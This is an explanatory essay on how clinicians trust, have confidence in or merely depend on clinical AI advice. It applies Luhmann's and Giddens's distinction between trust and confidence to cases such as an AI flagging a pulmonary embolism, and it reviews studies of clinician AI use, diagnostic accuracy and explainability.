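# Trust, confidence and reliance when clinicians can choose between AI advice and human judgement

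## Clinical AI advice and the clinician's options

Clinical AI systems take in data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a typed account of symptoms, and return advice about what is wrong or what to do. In most settings a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional) still makes the decision. The clinician can follow the advice or rely instead on their own judgement, a colleague's opinion or a further test. Sociologists, philosophers, computer scientists and doctors have written about how clinicians should treat such advice and how much a system should explain. Much of their disagreement arises because clinicians have alternatives to the AI's advice. On one sociological account, reliance counts as trust only when the person could have chosen otherwise.

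The law partly protects clinicians' freedom to decline AI advice. The European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and have the means to monitor them and intervene, as Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. It is harder to say how much of that freedom clinicians have in practice on a busy ward.

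Suppose an emergency physician reads a breathless patient's chest CT scan and is fairly sure it is clear. The physician then sees that an AI system has flagged a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, on the same scan. The patient may die if a real clot goes untreated, but the blood thinners used to treat it can cause serious bleeding and would bring no benefit if there is no clot.

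### What appears on the screen

The flag on the chest scan is an image finding, and most research has studied advice of roughly this kind. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, with systems that look for hip fractures on X-rays, bleeding inside the skull, or abnormalities in the video from a swallowed camera. The simplest output is a label, such as "embolism suspected". Many systems add a certainty score, such as 0.87. A clinician can read that score as an 87% chance of a clot only if someone has checked that, in similar patients, about 87 in every 100 flags with that score turn out to be right.

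An image system may also show a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the scan that most affected its output. One way to make a heat map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the system again and record how far the score for "clot" falls. The software repeats this for every patch and gives the strongest colour to those where the score fell most. On the chest scan, the physician might see a red blob over an artery in the lower right lung.

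Risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition, usually from data in the medical record. One system in the review ran within the electronic record and alerted clinicians when a patient's data suggested sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. There is no image to highlight, so the usual explanation is a list of the features that influenced the score. A common method takes the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's risk and divides it among the inputs. If the average is 5% and this patient scores 22%, the list might assign 8 of the 17 extra percentage points to low blood pressure, 6 to a raised white-cell count and 3 to age.

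Treatment recommendations propose an action, such as an antibiotic, a change of dose or a plan for an operation. Strong and colleagues counted 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning. Researchers find this advice harder to grade than a scan reading, and clinicians find it harder to check, because there is often no single correct answer.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond in prose to almost any question. What the clinician sees depends on how the model is set up. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians first diagnosed 40 cases unaided. They then saw a model's primary diagnosis and five alternatives for each case, with a warning that the content might be incomplete or wrong. Other tools cite journal articles or guidelines. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* describes a more unusual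 prototype, which gives the same case to more than 30 language models and sorts the diagnoses by how many models propose each one. A diagnosis from at least 30% of the models counts as primary, and one from 10 to 29% as an alternative. Rarer diagnoses stay on the screen as minority views. This is a little like asking several colleagues, but models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes.

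All of these displays leave the system a black box, meaning that its inputs and outputs are visible but its workings are not. A modern image reader is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of numbers that a training program adjusts on example scans until the outputs come out right. An engineer can print all of these numbers and still not find a reason for the flag that a physician would recognise. Hospitals may not even get the numbers, because of commercial secrecy. The red blob shows which part of the scan the system was sensitive to, but not whether it responded to a clot or to a blur from the patient's breathing in the same spot. A language model can write fluent reasons for its diagnosis, but those reasons are also output and need not match the computation that produced the diagnosis. Citations are different because a physician can check a claim against the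 cited paper without understanding the model, although the paper cannot show whether there is a clot in this particular artery.

### What the physician can do next

The clinician can accept the flag and start treatment, or reject it and look for another cause of the breathlessness. Either decision takes seconds. The other options take longer but provide more information.

The physician can go back to the scan and re-examine the artery under the red blob. This is the easiest check, and it often works well for image findings because the physician can see the evidence and is trained to read it. It works much less well for a risk score built from forty entries in the record. The physician can also ask a colleague, ideally a radiologist who specialises in chests, but a colleague who hears "the AI says there's a clot" before looking at the scan can't give a fully independent opinion. Another option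 is to order a further test, such as an ultrasound of the legs, where most of these clots start, or a different kind of lung scan. A test provides evidence that neither the physician nor the AI has seen, but it takes time and sometimes exposes the patient to more radiation. Mixed strategies are fairly common in medicine. For example, a worried physician might give a first dose of blood thinner and then wait for the radiologist.

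Not every system leaves all of these options open. Strong and colleagues describe three broad ways of working with AI. In the first, the AI assists or acts as a second reader, as with the chest scan. In the second, it drafts material such as a clinical note or a set of billing codes, which a person must verify and sign. In the third, triage, it ranks cases by urgency or allocates them between itself and human experts. A triage tool that moves a scan down the queue delays its review before any clinician has weighed the tool's advice, and the clinician may not know there was a ranking to disagree with.

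Legal risk also affects the choice. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, is quoted on this in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). He argues that if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care (what competent doctors ordinarily do) and the patient is harmed, the doctor has by definition violated the standard. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, and the doctor gains nothing legally from having followed the advice. Anderson expects this to slow the use of AI wherever it contradicts clinical judgement. With the chest scan, legal risk may well favour following the AI, since treating a suspected clot is ordinary medicine and the hospital's computer has a record that the physician overrode a warning.

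### How widely clinicians use AI

The best figures come from a *JAMA* study, which Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* described in October 2026. The study covered the use of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, by some 950,000 American clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period the clinicians submitted 270 million queries, roughly 280 each.

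A little over half of the queries (51.9%) related to clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. Clinicians therefore more often wanted to know what to do for a patient than how to read a disputed scan, the case that dominates the research literature. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, also stressed that clinicians often use the platform in areas where they lack specific expertise. This weakens the human alternative to the AI's advice. A cardiologist can test an answer about a heart drug against years of practice, but has much less basis for judging one about a skin disease unless a dermatologist is free to help.

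These numbers cover only one platform and exclude general chatbots and the image readers that hospitals run. They also count questions, which can't measure reliance because a query log doesn't show whether the clinician acted on the answer. A survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) covers AI use more broadly but in less detail. Of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% reported using AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023, according to Littrell.

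### AI against physicians working alone

By 2026 it is hard to argue that physicians are reliably better than AI at diagnosis from written cases, and so hard to justify treating AI advice only as a prompt to look again. On 22 October *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system works. Most medical AI takes all the symptoms, results and images at once and produces a diagnosis. MAI-DxO uses an "orchestrator", a program that makes a language model play a panel of clinical experts working on the case together. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. To imitate this back-and-forth, the evaluation opened each case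 with a short summary, and a separate gatekeeper model released further findings only on request.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

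These large gaps deserve to be taken seriously, but the physicians worked alone, without specialist teams, and a generalist would normally call someone about a baffling case. The study therefore compared AI with only one part of the human alternative. The journal's cases are also known for being unusual, and the gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 on the more ordinary set. All the cases were simulated, so the study did not test whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system while physicians evaluate them independently.

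Language models without such an orchestrator look more uneven. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested leading models on several stages of clinical reasoning, and HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarised the work in April. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Newer models have appeared since, and Microsoft's orchestrator in effect makes a model keep and revise such a list. But the weakness would matter to a physician deciding whether to overrule a model, because that physician most needs to see the rival explanations.

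*Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* found little evidence, in one hospital's unit, that a clinician would do better with a specialised medical model than with a general one. It compared the critical-care model Qiyuan 3.0.1 with three general models. Using the first 24 hours of data, Qiyuan and the general model DeepSeek V3.1 each ranked a correct diagnosis first in 68.5% of cases, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5.1 and 58.2% for Qwen3-32B. Using the complete record, all four models had a median of two correct diagnoses among their top three, with no significant difference between them. None of the models was more accurate with the complete record than with the first 24 hours of data.

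In a *JAMA* paper of September 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued that for cognitive medical work, care by AI alone is likely to be better than care by physicians, with or without AI. If they are right about the combination, the physician's power to overrule the AI does harm on average. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies they drew on were simulations. The evidence is also incomplete. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 reported how the AI did by itself. The other 31 cannot show whether the clinicians added anything to the AI.

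In late September, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told a summit in Washington that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Kennedy also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, regards it as malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. The next day, six organisations issued a joint statement, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The other signatories were the AMA, the American College of Surgeons and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, and obstetricians and gynaecologists. In the passages that Littrell quotes, they wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They welcomed AI as a source of new tools and insights, but objected to "pitting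 physicians against technology".

They argue that physicians do more than name diseases. Physicians also ask questions, see the patient in context and take responsibility for the care. Neither this argument nor the 83% score on written cases refutes the other. Kennedy argued that a physician with six minutes for a visit cannot read a record that can run to a thousand pages. That is a fair reason for consulting AI, perhaps even for requiring doctors to consult it. But the physician with the chest scan has already consulted it and still has to decide whether to act on the flag.

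## How confidence differs from trust

In everyday speech, trusting a hospital's AI and having confidence in it mean much the same thing. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished the two in his 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, and the idea that trust requires having an alternative comes largely from that essay. Luhmann wrote about politics, money and used cars, mentioned doctors only in passing, and did not discuss AI.

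Confidence and trust are both expectations that can turn out wrong. For Luhmann, confidence is the normal case. People go out each morning without a weapon and expect that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them. They ignore the possibility of disappointment partly because it is remote and partly because they would not know what else to do. Trust begins with a decision, such as whether to hire a babysitter and leave that person alone in the flat for the evening. A parent can avoid that risk, but only by giving up the evening out.

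The two attitudes also lead to different reactions when things go wrong. The injured pedestrian blames the driver or the car. The parent may well blame the babysitter, but also has to consider their own part and may regret the choice. Suppose the physician with the chest scan starts blood thinners because of the AI's flag, the patient bleeds, and the "clot" turns out to be a blur. A physician who had thought of phoning the radiologist and decided against it will think "I should have called". One who took the flag as a plain fact, like the name on the patient's wristband, will blame the software. Both physicians relied on the AI, meaning that they acted on its advice, and nobody could tell from the prescription which attitude they had.

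### Damage, regret and perception

Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the potential damage may be greater than the advantage sought. A parent who hires a babysitter gains a pleasant evening but risks harm to the child. If the worst outcome were minor, the parent would judge the risk acceptable and go out without needing to trust the babysitter.

Taken literally, this condition excludes some medical decisions that seem to involve trust. If an AI system reports a chest scan as clear and a busy physician does not reread it, the physician saves a few minutes but the patient may die, so this can be trust. If the system instead flags a clot and the physician treats it, a correct flag may save the patient's life, while a false one may lead to serious bleeding. Because the possible gain is about as large as the possible damage, following the flag would not count as trust, even though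 the physician had other options and could bitterly regret the choice. Two sentences later, Luhmann states the condition more loosely, saying that trust is required only if a bad outcome would make the person regret the action. This version covers both scans and suits clinical advice better, because the possible benefit and the possible harm are often both large.

The distinction also depends on how people perceive their situation, and not on how probable disappointment is. Imagine one AI tool that is wrong on one scan in 20 and another that is wrong on one in 2,000. One physician takes every output of the first tool without a thought. Another decides each time whether to follow the second. The first physician has confidence in the worse tool, and the second trusts the better one. What matters is whether a person sees the possible disappointment as depending on their own earlier behaviour.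 If they do, Luhmann speaks of risk, and if they don't, of danger. (This sits a little awkwardly with the remark about acceptable risks, since it is hard to judge a risk acceptable without some idea of how probable the harm is.)

Luhmann also claims that a person who refrains from action runs no risk. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens objected in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that inaction is often risky. In medicine, a physician who does nothing about the flag risks leaving a clot untreated. Luhmann seems to concede the point near the end of the essay, where he describes risk as possible damage that follows from people's "own action or omission". So the alternative to AI advice also carries risk, and a clinician may come to regret choosing it.

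### How one attitude turns into the other

Confidence can turn into trust when people gain a way to avoid the relationship, or come to believe they have one. Luhmann gives elections as an example. People who cannot remove their government can only expect it to behave well, but voters choose a government and may regret their choice. Trust turns back into confidence when the belief spreads that voting makes no difference.

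A hospital could bring about the same change by giving physicians an alternative to its software. Suppose the software writes findings directly into the record, and physicians act on them as they would on a patient's date of birth. The hospital then adds a button that sends the scan to a radiologist instead. The software is as accurate as before, but a physician who notices the button and still accepts the software's finding has made a choice. If the physicians learn that no radiologist ever answers, they will stop thinking of the button as an option, and their trust will revert to confidence.

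People usually need both confidence and trust at once. Luhmann points out that taking part in an economy requires confidence in money, while choosing how to invest it requires trust. Similarly, a physician needs confidence in the scan to weigh the AI's flag. She takes for granted that the scan belongs to this patient and that the artery it shows is real.

Luhmann argues that people who lack confidence in a system feel alienated from it, which may have no immediate effect on the system, whereas people who lack trust withdraw. One of his examples is that they do not get medication early. On a ward, staff who have lost confidence in a compulsory AI system might complain but keep using it. Staff who have lost trust in an optional system would stop using it, so only the loss of trust would show up in usage figures.

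People in the same situation may have either confidence or trust. According to Luhmann, a sick person can see going to a doctor either as unavoidable, which is confidence in the medical system, or as a risky choice over suffering alone, which is trust. This makes trust hard to measure, because asking clinicians whether they trust an AI tool will not separate the two attitudes. Researchers would have to ask what else the clinicians considered doing and whom they would blame if the advice were wrong.

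### Four hard cases

Luhmann's definitions are harder to apply when people do not think of an alternative that exists, or think of one they cannot have. Such cases are common in hospitals.

A hospital analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, and physicians act on such results all day without considering another way to get them. On Luhmann's definition they have confidence in the machine, even if they would say that they trust it. Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, interviewed 20 people involved with software that helps to diagnose rare diseases from photographs of faces. One of them trusted a stethoscope after using it for nearly 40 years, but trusted an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, only if someone experienced had placed the leads. The answer about the ECG is closer to trust in Luhmann's sense,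 because the speaker had in mind a way the tracing could mislead. A physician can also go from having confidence in the analyser to deciding whether to trust it. If a healthy-looking patient's potassium comes back dangerously high, an experienced physician will suspect that blood cells burst in the tube and will send a second sample. Until the new result arrives, the physician has to decide whether to accept the first one.

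Unquestioning reliance on a machine is not obviously a fault. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 articles, reports a warning that "tacit" trust in medical AI may be dangerous. The review compares this trust, which amounts to confidence, to the way people drive cars without understanding them. The warning is persuasive for an AI tool that nobody checks after installation. As an objection to confidence in general it is too broad, because it would also rule out relying on the potassium result. Even if the physician never questions the analyser, laboratory staff regularly test it on samples whose contents they know.

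Some AI systems could decide which scans a radiologist sees. The radiologist gets no advice to follow or reject about the scans that the software removes. A radiologist who does not know about the filter has no attitude to it and simply expects the worklist to be complete, and that expectation is confidence. The managers who installed the filter, by contrast, could have paid radiologists to read every scan, and they may regret their decision if a cancer turns up among the removed ones. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel of experts agreed to define trust in health AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. The managers, not the radiologist, gave the filter that power. The radiologist could come to trust the filter if the software let them open the removed scans or showed them a random sample.

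Suppose the physician is reading the chest scan at three in the morning in a small hospital, where no radiologist can look at it until eight. A physician who reads such scans well can still choose between the AI's advice and their own judgement, or give a first dose and wait for the radiologist. The case is harder if the finding is beyond the physician's competence and treatment cannot wait. This physician knows that a radiologist's reading would be better, and so has considered an alternative to the AI. But because no radiologist is available, the physician cannot be said to choose the AI over that alternative.

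Luhmann would probably call this "unavoidable confidence". The essay says that people who cannot opt out of a system can only feel unhappy and complain, which describes the shift fairly well. But it is a stretch to say that someone who doubts the output has confidence in it. Hallowell and colleagues write that people without other options may behave "as if" they trust, because they are locked into a dependency. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) notes that some patients may likewise accept AI without trusting the system because they have no other way to get a diagnosis or treatment. A review of emergency care, *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (2026), suggests that trust may not be a useful concept in that setting. *Reworking the sociology of trust*,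 by the health sociologists Meyer and Ward (2009), separates trust from dependence, and dependence seems the best word for the night shift. The physician relies on the AI with neither confidence nor trust, and if the advice is wrong, much of the blame belongs to whoever left the shift without a specialist.

**The routine tool.** A physician who compared every flag with the scan in the first month may be signing them off without looking a year later. One of the people whom Hallowell and colleagues interviewed expected the face-reading software to become "just what everybody gets used to using". A data scientist in an interview study by Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), *Beyond the algorithm*, made a similar forecast for AI in radiology. Doctors may have distrusted MRI scanners at first, the data scientist said, and now they cannot do without them, though they have no way of checking the images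 against the inside of the body. (Surgeons and pathologists do sometimes get to check, but not while someone is reading the scan.)

Luhmann's essay supports classifying this case as either trust or confidence. He allows that trust can be "a matter of routine and normal behaviour", which suggests that an old decision can still count as trust. But he also places anyone who does not consider alternatives in a situation of confidence. Asking about blame does not settle the question, because a physician who misses a clot this way will probably think "I should have looked", which is the regret typical of trust, even though they made no choice at that moment.

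Giddens avoids the problem by treating trust as a continuous state and as a type of confidence instead of its opposite. He defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, where that confidence expresses faith in the person's honour or love, or in technical principles that the one who trusts does not understand. Someone who climbs the stairs at home trusts the architect's and builder's knowledge without thinking about it. By this definition, clinicians would trust both the routine tool and the analyser. But the definition does not distinguish a physician who chose to rely on a tool from one who never noticed the choice, and that difference matters if clinicians are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

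It seems better to separate the physician's attitude to the tool from their attitude to each flag. A physician who once decided to rely on the tool, and would reconsider after a software update or a run of odd results, trusts the tool and has confidence in each flag. If the physician is no longer willing to reconsider, only confidence remains.

### Rival uses of the words

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes an analysis that collected over 300 definitions of trust. Definitions of confidence also conflict. Berger and colleagues use the word for a patient's rational evaluation of a technology's competence and reliability, which is nearly the reverse of Luhmann's sense. Schuitmaker and colleagues report a proposal that physicians should aim for confidence in AI instead of trust, where confidence means believing that what has happened once will happen again.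 An influential 1995 model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman looks closer to Luhmann's view because it applies confidence, rather than trust, to situations without risk. However, Luhmann's pedestrian is at risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but does not see the danger as the result of a choice.

Some of these disputes are only about words, and the two sides would describe every case in the same way once they agreed on definitions. One example comes from the English health service. *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence* is part of a report on healthcare workers and AI by Health Education England, which oversaw their training at the time. It treats trust as typically binary, while confidence varies by degree and can differ from one output to the next. A physician might consider the embolism software sound in general but have little confidence in its flag on a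 particular scan, perhaps because the patient moved. High confidence in an output is therefore not always desirable, and clinicians should balance what the AI tells them against conventional clinical information.

A clinician who does that is weighing an alternative, so what Health Education England calls appropriate confidence is much closer to Luhmann's trust than to Luhmann's confidence. The two sides could swap terms without changing their advice. The claim that trust is binary is about more than terms, and it is doubtful, because physicians trust a colleague with some cases and not others, and trust that colleague a little more after each good call. But the recommendation does not depend on this claim. Its useful part is separating the judgement about the system from the judgement about the particular output, which clinicians can do using either set of terms.

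Giddens holds that people need trust because they lack full information, and would not need to trust a system whose workings they fully understood. Cano Abadía and Goisauf likewise write that complete knowledge would make trust unnecessary. This seems wrong if "complete" knowledge covers only how the system works. Some risk scores for embolism simply add up points for factors such as a fast pulse or recent surgery. A physician can understand every step and still not know whether this patient has a clot. Following the score against their own impression is still a choice the physician might regret, so Luhmann's account fits the case better. The disagreement between Giddens and Luhmann affects what explanations of AI advice can achieve, which Pieters discussed in *Explanation and trust* (2011).

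The dispute that matters most in practice is over what confidence should rest on. *Data for sale* (Graham, 2021) argues that patients should share health data with commercial companies out of confidence rather than trust. Graham defines confidence as something like "assured reliance", where people rely on others because rules and sanctions make the outcome predictable. Trust, as in many philosophical accounts, also requires a belief about the other party's motives or commitments. For example, a driver goes through a green light out of confidence in the traffic system, without any view about the other drivers' characters.

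Graham cites Luhmann but drops his test of whether the person considered alternatives, so the two accounts classify some cases differently. Suppose a physician considers calling a radiologist but follows the AI's flag instead, because a regulator has approved the software and the hospital audits it. Luhmann would call this trust, because the physician chose and may regret the choice, whereas Graham would call it confidence, because the physician is counting on rules and audits and not on anyone's goodwill. Graham is right that replacing trust with confidence changes more than how people talk, because it shifts the burden from judging a company's character to building a system with enforceable duties.

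Hallowell and colleagues complain that Graham never clearly separates assured reliance from mere reliance. The criticism is partly fair, because Graham speaks of guarantees but admits that no realistic system can rule out people who break the rules, which makes assurance a matter of degree. But assured reliance does add the possibility of sanctions. A company that misuses data under an enforceable agreement can be fined, whereas a passenger has no one to penalise when a normally punctual bus is late.

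Graham's account applies only partly to clinical AI. Rules can require a manufacturer to test its embolism software and a hospital to monitor it, and can make someone liable if it proves defective. Such rules are a good basis for confidence in the product, but a physician can't infer from them that a particular flag is right, because even well-regulated software will sometimes flag a blur as a clot.

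## Why clinicians ask for more than confidence

Regulation, audits and long habit can all give a physician confidence in embolism software. Many clinicians say they want more than that before they act on its advice. An argument in five steps supports them:

1. A clinician who receives AI advice can act on human judgement instead.
2. Following the advice is therefore a choice.
3. The clinician answers for that choice to the patient, to colleagues and to themselves.
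4. A choice that one must answer for needs grounds for preferring this option to the other.
5. Familiarity with the tool, and a general assurance that it works, do not supply such grounds for the case at hand.

If every step of the argument holds, a physician who starts blood thinners because the software flagged a scan needs some reason to prefer the flag to their own reading of that scan. An explanation of how the software works could provide that reason, but so might a second look at the artery or a call to a radiologist.

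### Having an alternative and making a choice

Clinicians can usually act on their own judgement, though not on a night shift with a scan beyond their competence, and they can lose that ability over time. A specialist in rare genetic diseases told Hallowell and colleagues that the face-reading software was not yet good enough, and that only experienced clinicians could tell. The specialist worried that in ten or fifteen years, when such clinicians have retired, someone who follows the software without thinking may get the diagnosis wrong. In *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026), two of the 18 radiologists interviewed at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich had a similar worry about trainees who always work with AI, which one compared to learning to drive only in automatic cars.

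Clinicians can have an alternative to AI advice and still follow the advice without considering that alternative. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. One participant had noticed that some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision" once it has pointed to something. In Luhmann's terms, those reviewers have confidence rather than trust, because they never considered doing otherwise.

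The argument still holds, because people are also responsible for options they should have considered. A physician who signs off a "clear" scan without looking at it, and misses a clot, can't defend the decision by saying they never thought to look. The rest of the argument requires only that the physician could have looked.

### Who answers to whom

Several of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants firmly believed that they, as clinicians, were responsible for the final decision and accountable to the patient. If a wrong interpretation reaches the patient, one said, "the error is from the radiologist". Among the radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, nine of 18 would take full responsibility for AI-related errors and four were unsure. Another four put the responsibility on the developers, particularly where the AI works without human supervision. That last group fits the argument quite well, since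 an unsupervised system leaves the clinician nothing to choose. (All of this is about who ought to answer, which may differ from whom a court would hold liable.)

Clinicians also answer to the people they work with. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on ethnographic studies of breast cancer screening and cancer treatment planning. It criticises research on trustworthy AI for typically picturing one user in front of one system, which leaves out organisational accountability. The paper argues that this accountability affects how people reason about AI and whether they trust it. If this is right, clinicians need grounds for relying on AI that their colleagues would accept, and a private feeling that the software is usually right would carry little weight in a meeting about a patient's treatment.

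Khumalo and Alaqra's participants readily accepted responsibility, yet they did not see a lack of explainability as a significant obstacle in image-based diagnosis. This seems to conflict with the argument that clinicians need grounds for a choice they must answer for. If that argument is right, these participants should have wanted explanations more than anyone.

This is probably because they could judge the output by looking at the image. Some of the tools they discussed outline organs on a scan so that radiotherapy can avoid them, and a specialist who sees a badly drawn outline can redraw it. King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) similarly reports that radiotherapy staff were overwhelmingly positive about software that drew these outlines. The software produced the routine first draft and left judgement, correction and accountability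 to the staff. An explanation adds little when the output is this easy to check. Clinicians would probably ask for more with risk scores, which are harder to check.

### When the advice and the clinician disagree

Suppose a physician thinks a chest scan shows a clot, and the software then flags one. The treatment is the same whichever reading the physician relies on, and nobody will ask why they preferred one to the other. Having a reason to choose one reading over the other becomes important only when the two differ.

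A study at an HIV clinic in South Carolina supports this, though not strongly. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, recruited 16 staff. Four were physicians, and the rest included nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Participants thought aloud while exploring a prototype, then completed a survey and an interview. The prototype showed three patients at low, medium and high risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. It also listed the features behind a prediction. The researchers produced this list with LIME, a method that estimates which features mattered most by slightly varying a patient's data and measuring how the model's output changes.

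Wu and colleagues concluded that trust was "conditional and comparative": clinicians judged the AI's predictions against their own assessments. They also concluded that participants most often wanted explanations when the two differed. The participant quoted on this point would click for an explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk but they felt the risk was moderate or low, and probably wouldn't bother if the ratings matched.

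That is one person predicting how they would behave. The model was not running during the sessions, and the researchers told participants that the risk levels on the screen were only illustrations. So no participant had to deal with a real prediction that contradicted their view of a real patient.

A data scientist in the rare-disease interviews expected clinicians to accept the software when it supported a diagnosis they already had from a genetic test, but thought the interesting situation comes "when the face disagrees". *Unlocking the black box* (Hassan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how experts judge high-stakes cases in which they disagree with an AI's prediction, and it also emphasises the need for explanation in those cases.

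Clinicians who ask for reasons only when they disagree with the AI will tend to catch errors that only the AI makes and miss the ones they share with it. If a physician and the software both mistake the same blur for a clot, the physician won't recheck the scan or the flag. Their agreement is some evidence that both are right, but much weaker evidence if the physician saw the flag before reading the scan.

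### The objection from drugs and blood tests

Clinicians accept many things on their track record alone. One of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees would trust diagnostic AI as they would a new heart drug, on the strength of a good randomised trial alone. Some of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants asked why AI should earn less trust than other technology that health professionals already rely on. If a trial is enough for a drug, and a well-run laboratory is enough for a potassium result, demanding further reasons to trust AI advice in each particular case looks like a double standard.

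However, physicians usually have no estimate of their own to compare with a potassium result, because they can't judge the level by looking at a tube of blood. With the chest scan, the physician and the software read the same image and may reach opposite conclusions. When a laboratory result does conflict with what the physician sees, as with the implausibly high potassium, the laboratory's record is no longer enough. Doctors also learn to read an ECG tracing themselves before accepting the automatic interpretation that many machines print next to it. So clinicians seem to apply the same standard to old and new technology, and it looks like two standards only because laboratory results rarely give them a reason to ask for more.

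This reply is less convincing for drugs. A prescriber nearly always has an alternative, such as another drug or no drug, and is responsible for the choice. Yet average results from a trial are often considered enough to justify a prescription, even though nobody can say whether this particular patient will benefit.

Unlike a general assurance, a trial compares the drug with an alternative, and it usually also shows the prescriber when the average result may not apply, for example in patients with failing kidneys. A comparable record for AI would show how the software performs against clinicians when the two disagree, and for which patients it does badly.

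An invented example shows the limits of such a record. Suppose that over 1,000 chest scans the software is right about clots on 950 and the physician on 900. They disagree on 110 scans, and the software is right on 80 of those, or about 73%. With no other information, the physician should follow the software when they disagree. Now suppose that the patient had moved during 20 of the 110 scans, and that the physician was right on 15 of those 20. A physician who can see that this patient moved has a good reason to reject the software's flag, and could not have learned that from the overall accuracy figures.

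The fifth step is therefore too strong. Unlike a general assurance that a tool works, a record of who was right when the tool and clinicians disagreed can give grounds for preferring the tool in a particular case, provided the clinician has no sign that this case is an exception.

Years of using a tool teach a clinician little about its accuracy if nobody reports which answers were wrong. One participant in the HIV study, who described themselves as inherently distrustful of AI, was open to using it in parallel with their normal work for a time. The data scientist in the rare-disease interviews called this the stereotypical way to introduce a new diagnostic technology. Parallel use lets clinicians compare the tool's answers with their own, at least where something like a genetic test can later show which were right.

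Another interviewee in the rare-disease study objected that many clinical experts are black boxes too and can hardly explain how they arrive at a list of possible diagnoses. That is true, and a colleague who could say only "I just know" would leave the physician in much the same position as software that gives only a confidence score. But a colleague who sees a clot where the physician sees none can usually point to the artery when asked. The face-reading software, according to the data scientist, produces something like "83.2%" and cannot show whether the nose or the ears led to it, although clinicians compare faces by such features.

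### What clinicians say they want

Nearly all clinicians endorse transparency when asked directly. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 and interviewed 11. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. While 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

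The gap between these figures doesn't establish that trust depends on transparency and not on assumed reliability, although Darla and colleagues take it to suggest this. One statement concerns what would raise trust and the other how good AI is, so a person could consistently agree with both or neither. The other 53% did not all consider AI unreliable, because the middle answer on the five-point scale was neutral. The 79% figure also measures what clinicians believe about trust, and only 22 of the respondents had used AI in clinical practice.

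It is less clear whether explanations actually raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, covered seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

Of 18 radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich, all with direct experience of AI, 17 named accuracy and reliability as key to their trust, while nine mentioned transparency. Most did not want full technical details. Many compared AI to a CT or MRI scanner, which they understand well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. Three would accept some false alarms if they could check them quickly, and a common example was software that flags pulmonary embolism. These counts record who raised a theme in conversation, so the nine who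 didn't mention transparency may still care about it.

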